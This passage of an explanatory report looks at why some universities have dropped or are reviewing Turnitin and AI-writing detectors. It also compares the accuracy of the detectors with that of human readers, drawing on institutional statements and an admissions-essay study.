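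Other universities have left Turnitin or are reconsidering it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so their decisions are not evidence that its detector makes too many mistakes. Southampton declined to renew its contract over the alleged use of students' work to train AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusation. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College London is reviewing its use of Turnitin for the same reason. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the American university let its contract lapse because the terms had changed.

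Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about their policies for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Some had stopped using detectors and one had never adopted them. Many stressed that a detector's result isn't conclusive evidence of misconduct. The University of Melbourne still gives its staff Turnitin's AI reports, in which an asterisk means a score below 20 percent, according to the university's guide, *Turnitin*.

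The case for keeping a detector is that the alternatives have weaknesses too. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre advises against using detectors in assessment, but it also warns that tracking how students write has limitations and risks. Teachers are less accurate than a good detector. In the admissions study, five admissions officers read up to 100 essays each and rated how likely it was that an AI had written them. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels, and GPTZero had labelled as human about a third of the essays they suspected. If a university switches detection off but lets staff act on suspicion, it may accuse more innocent students than before.
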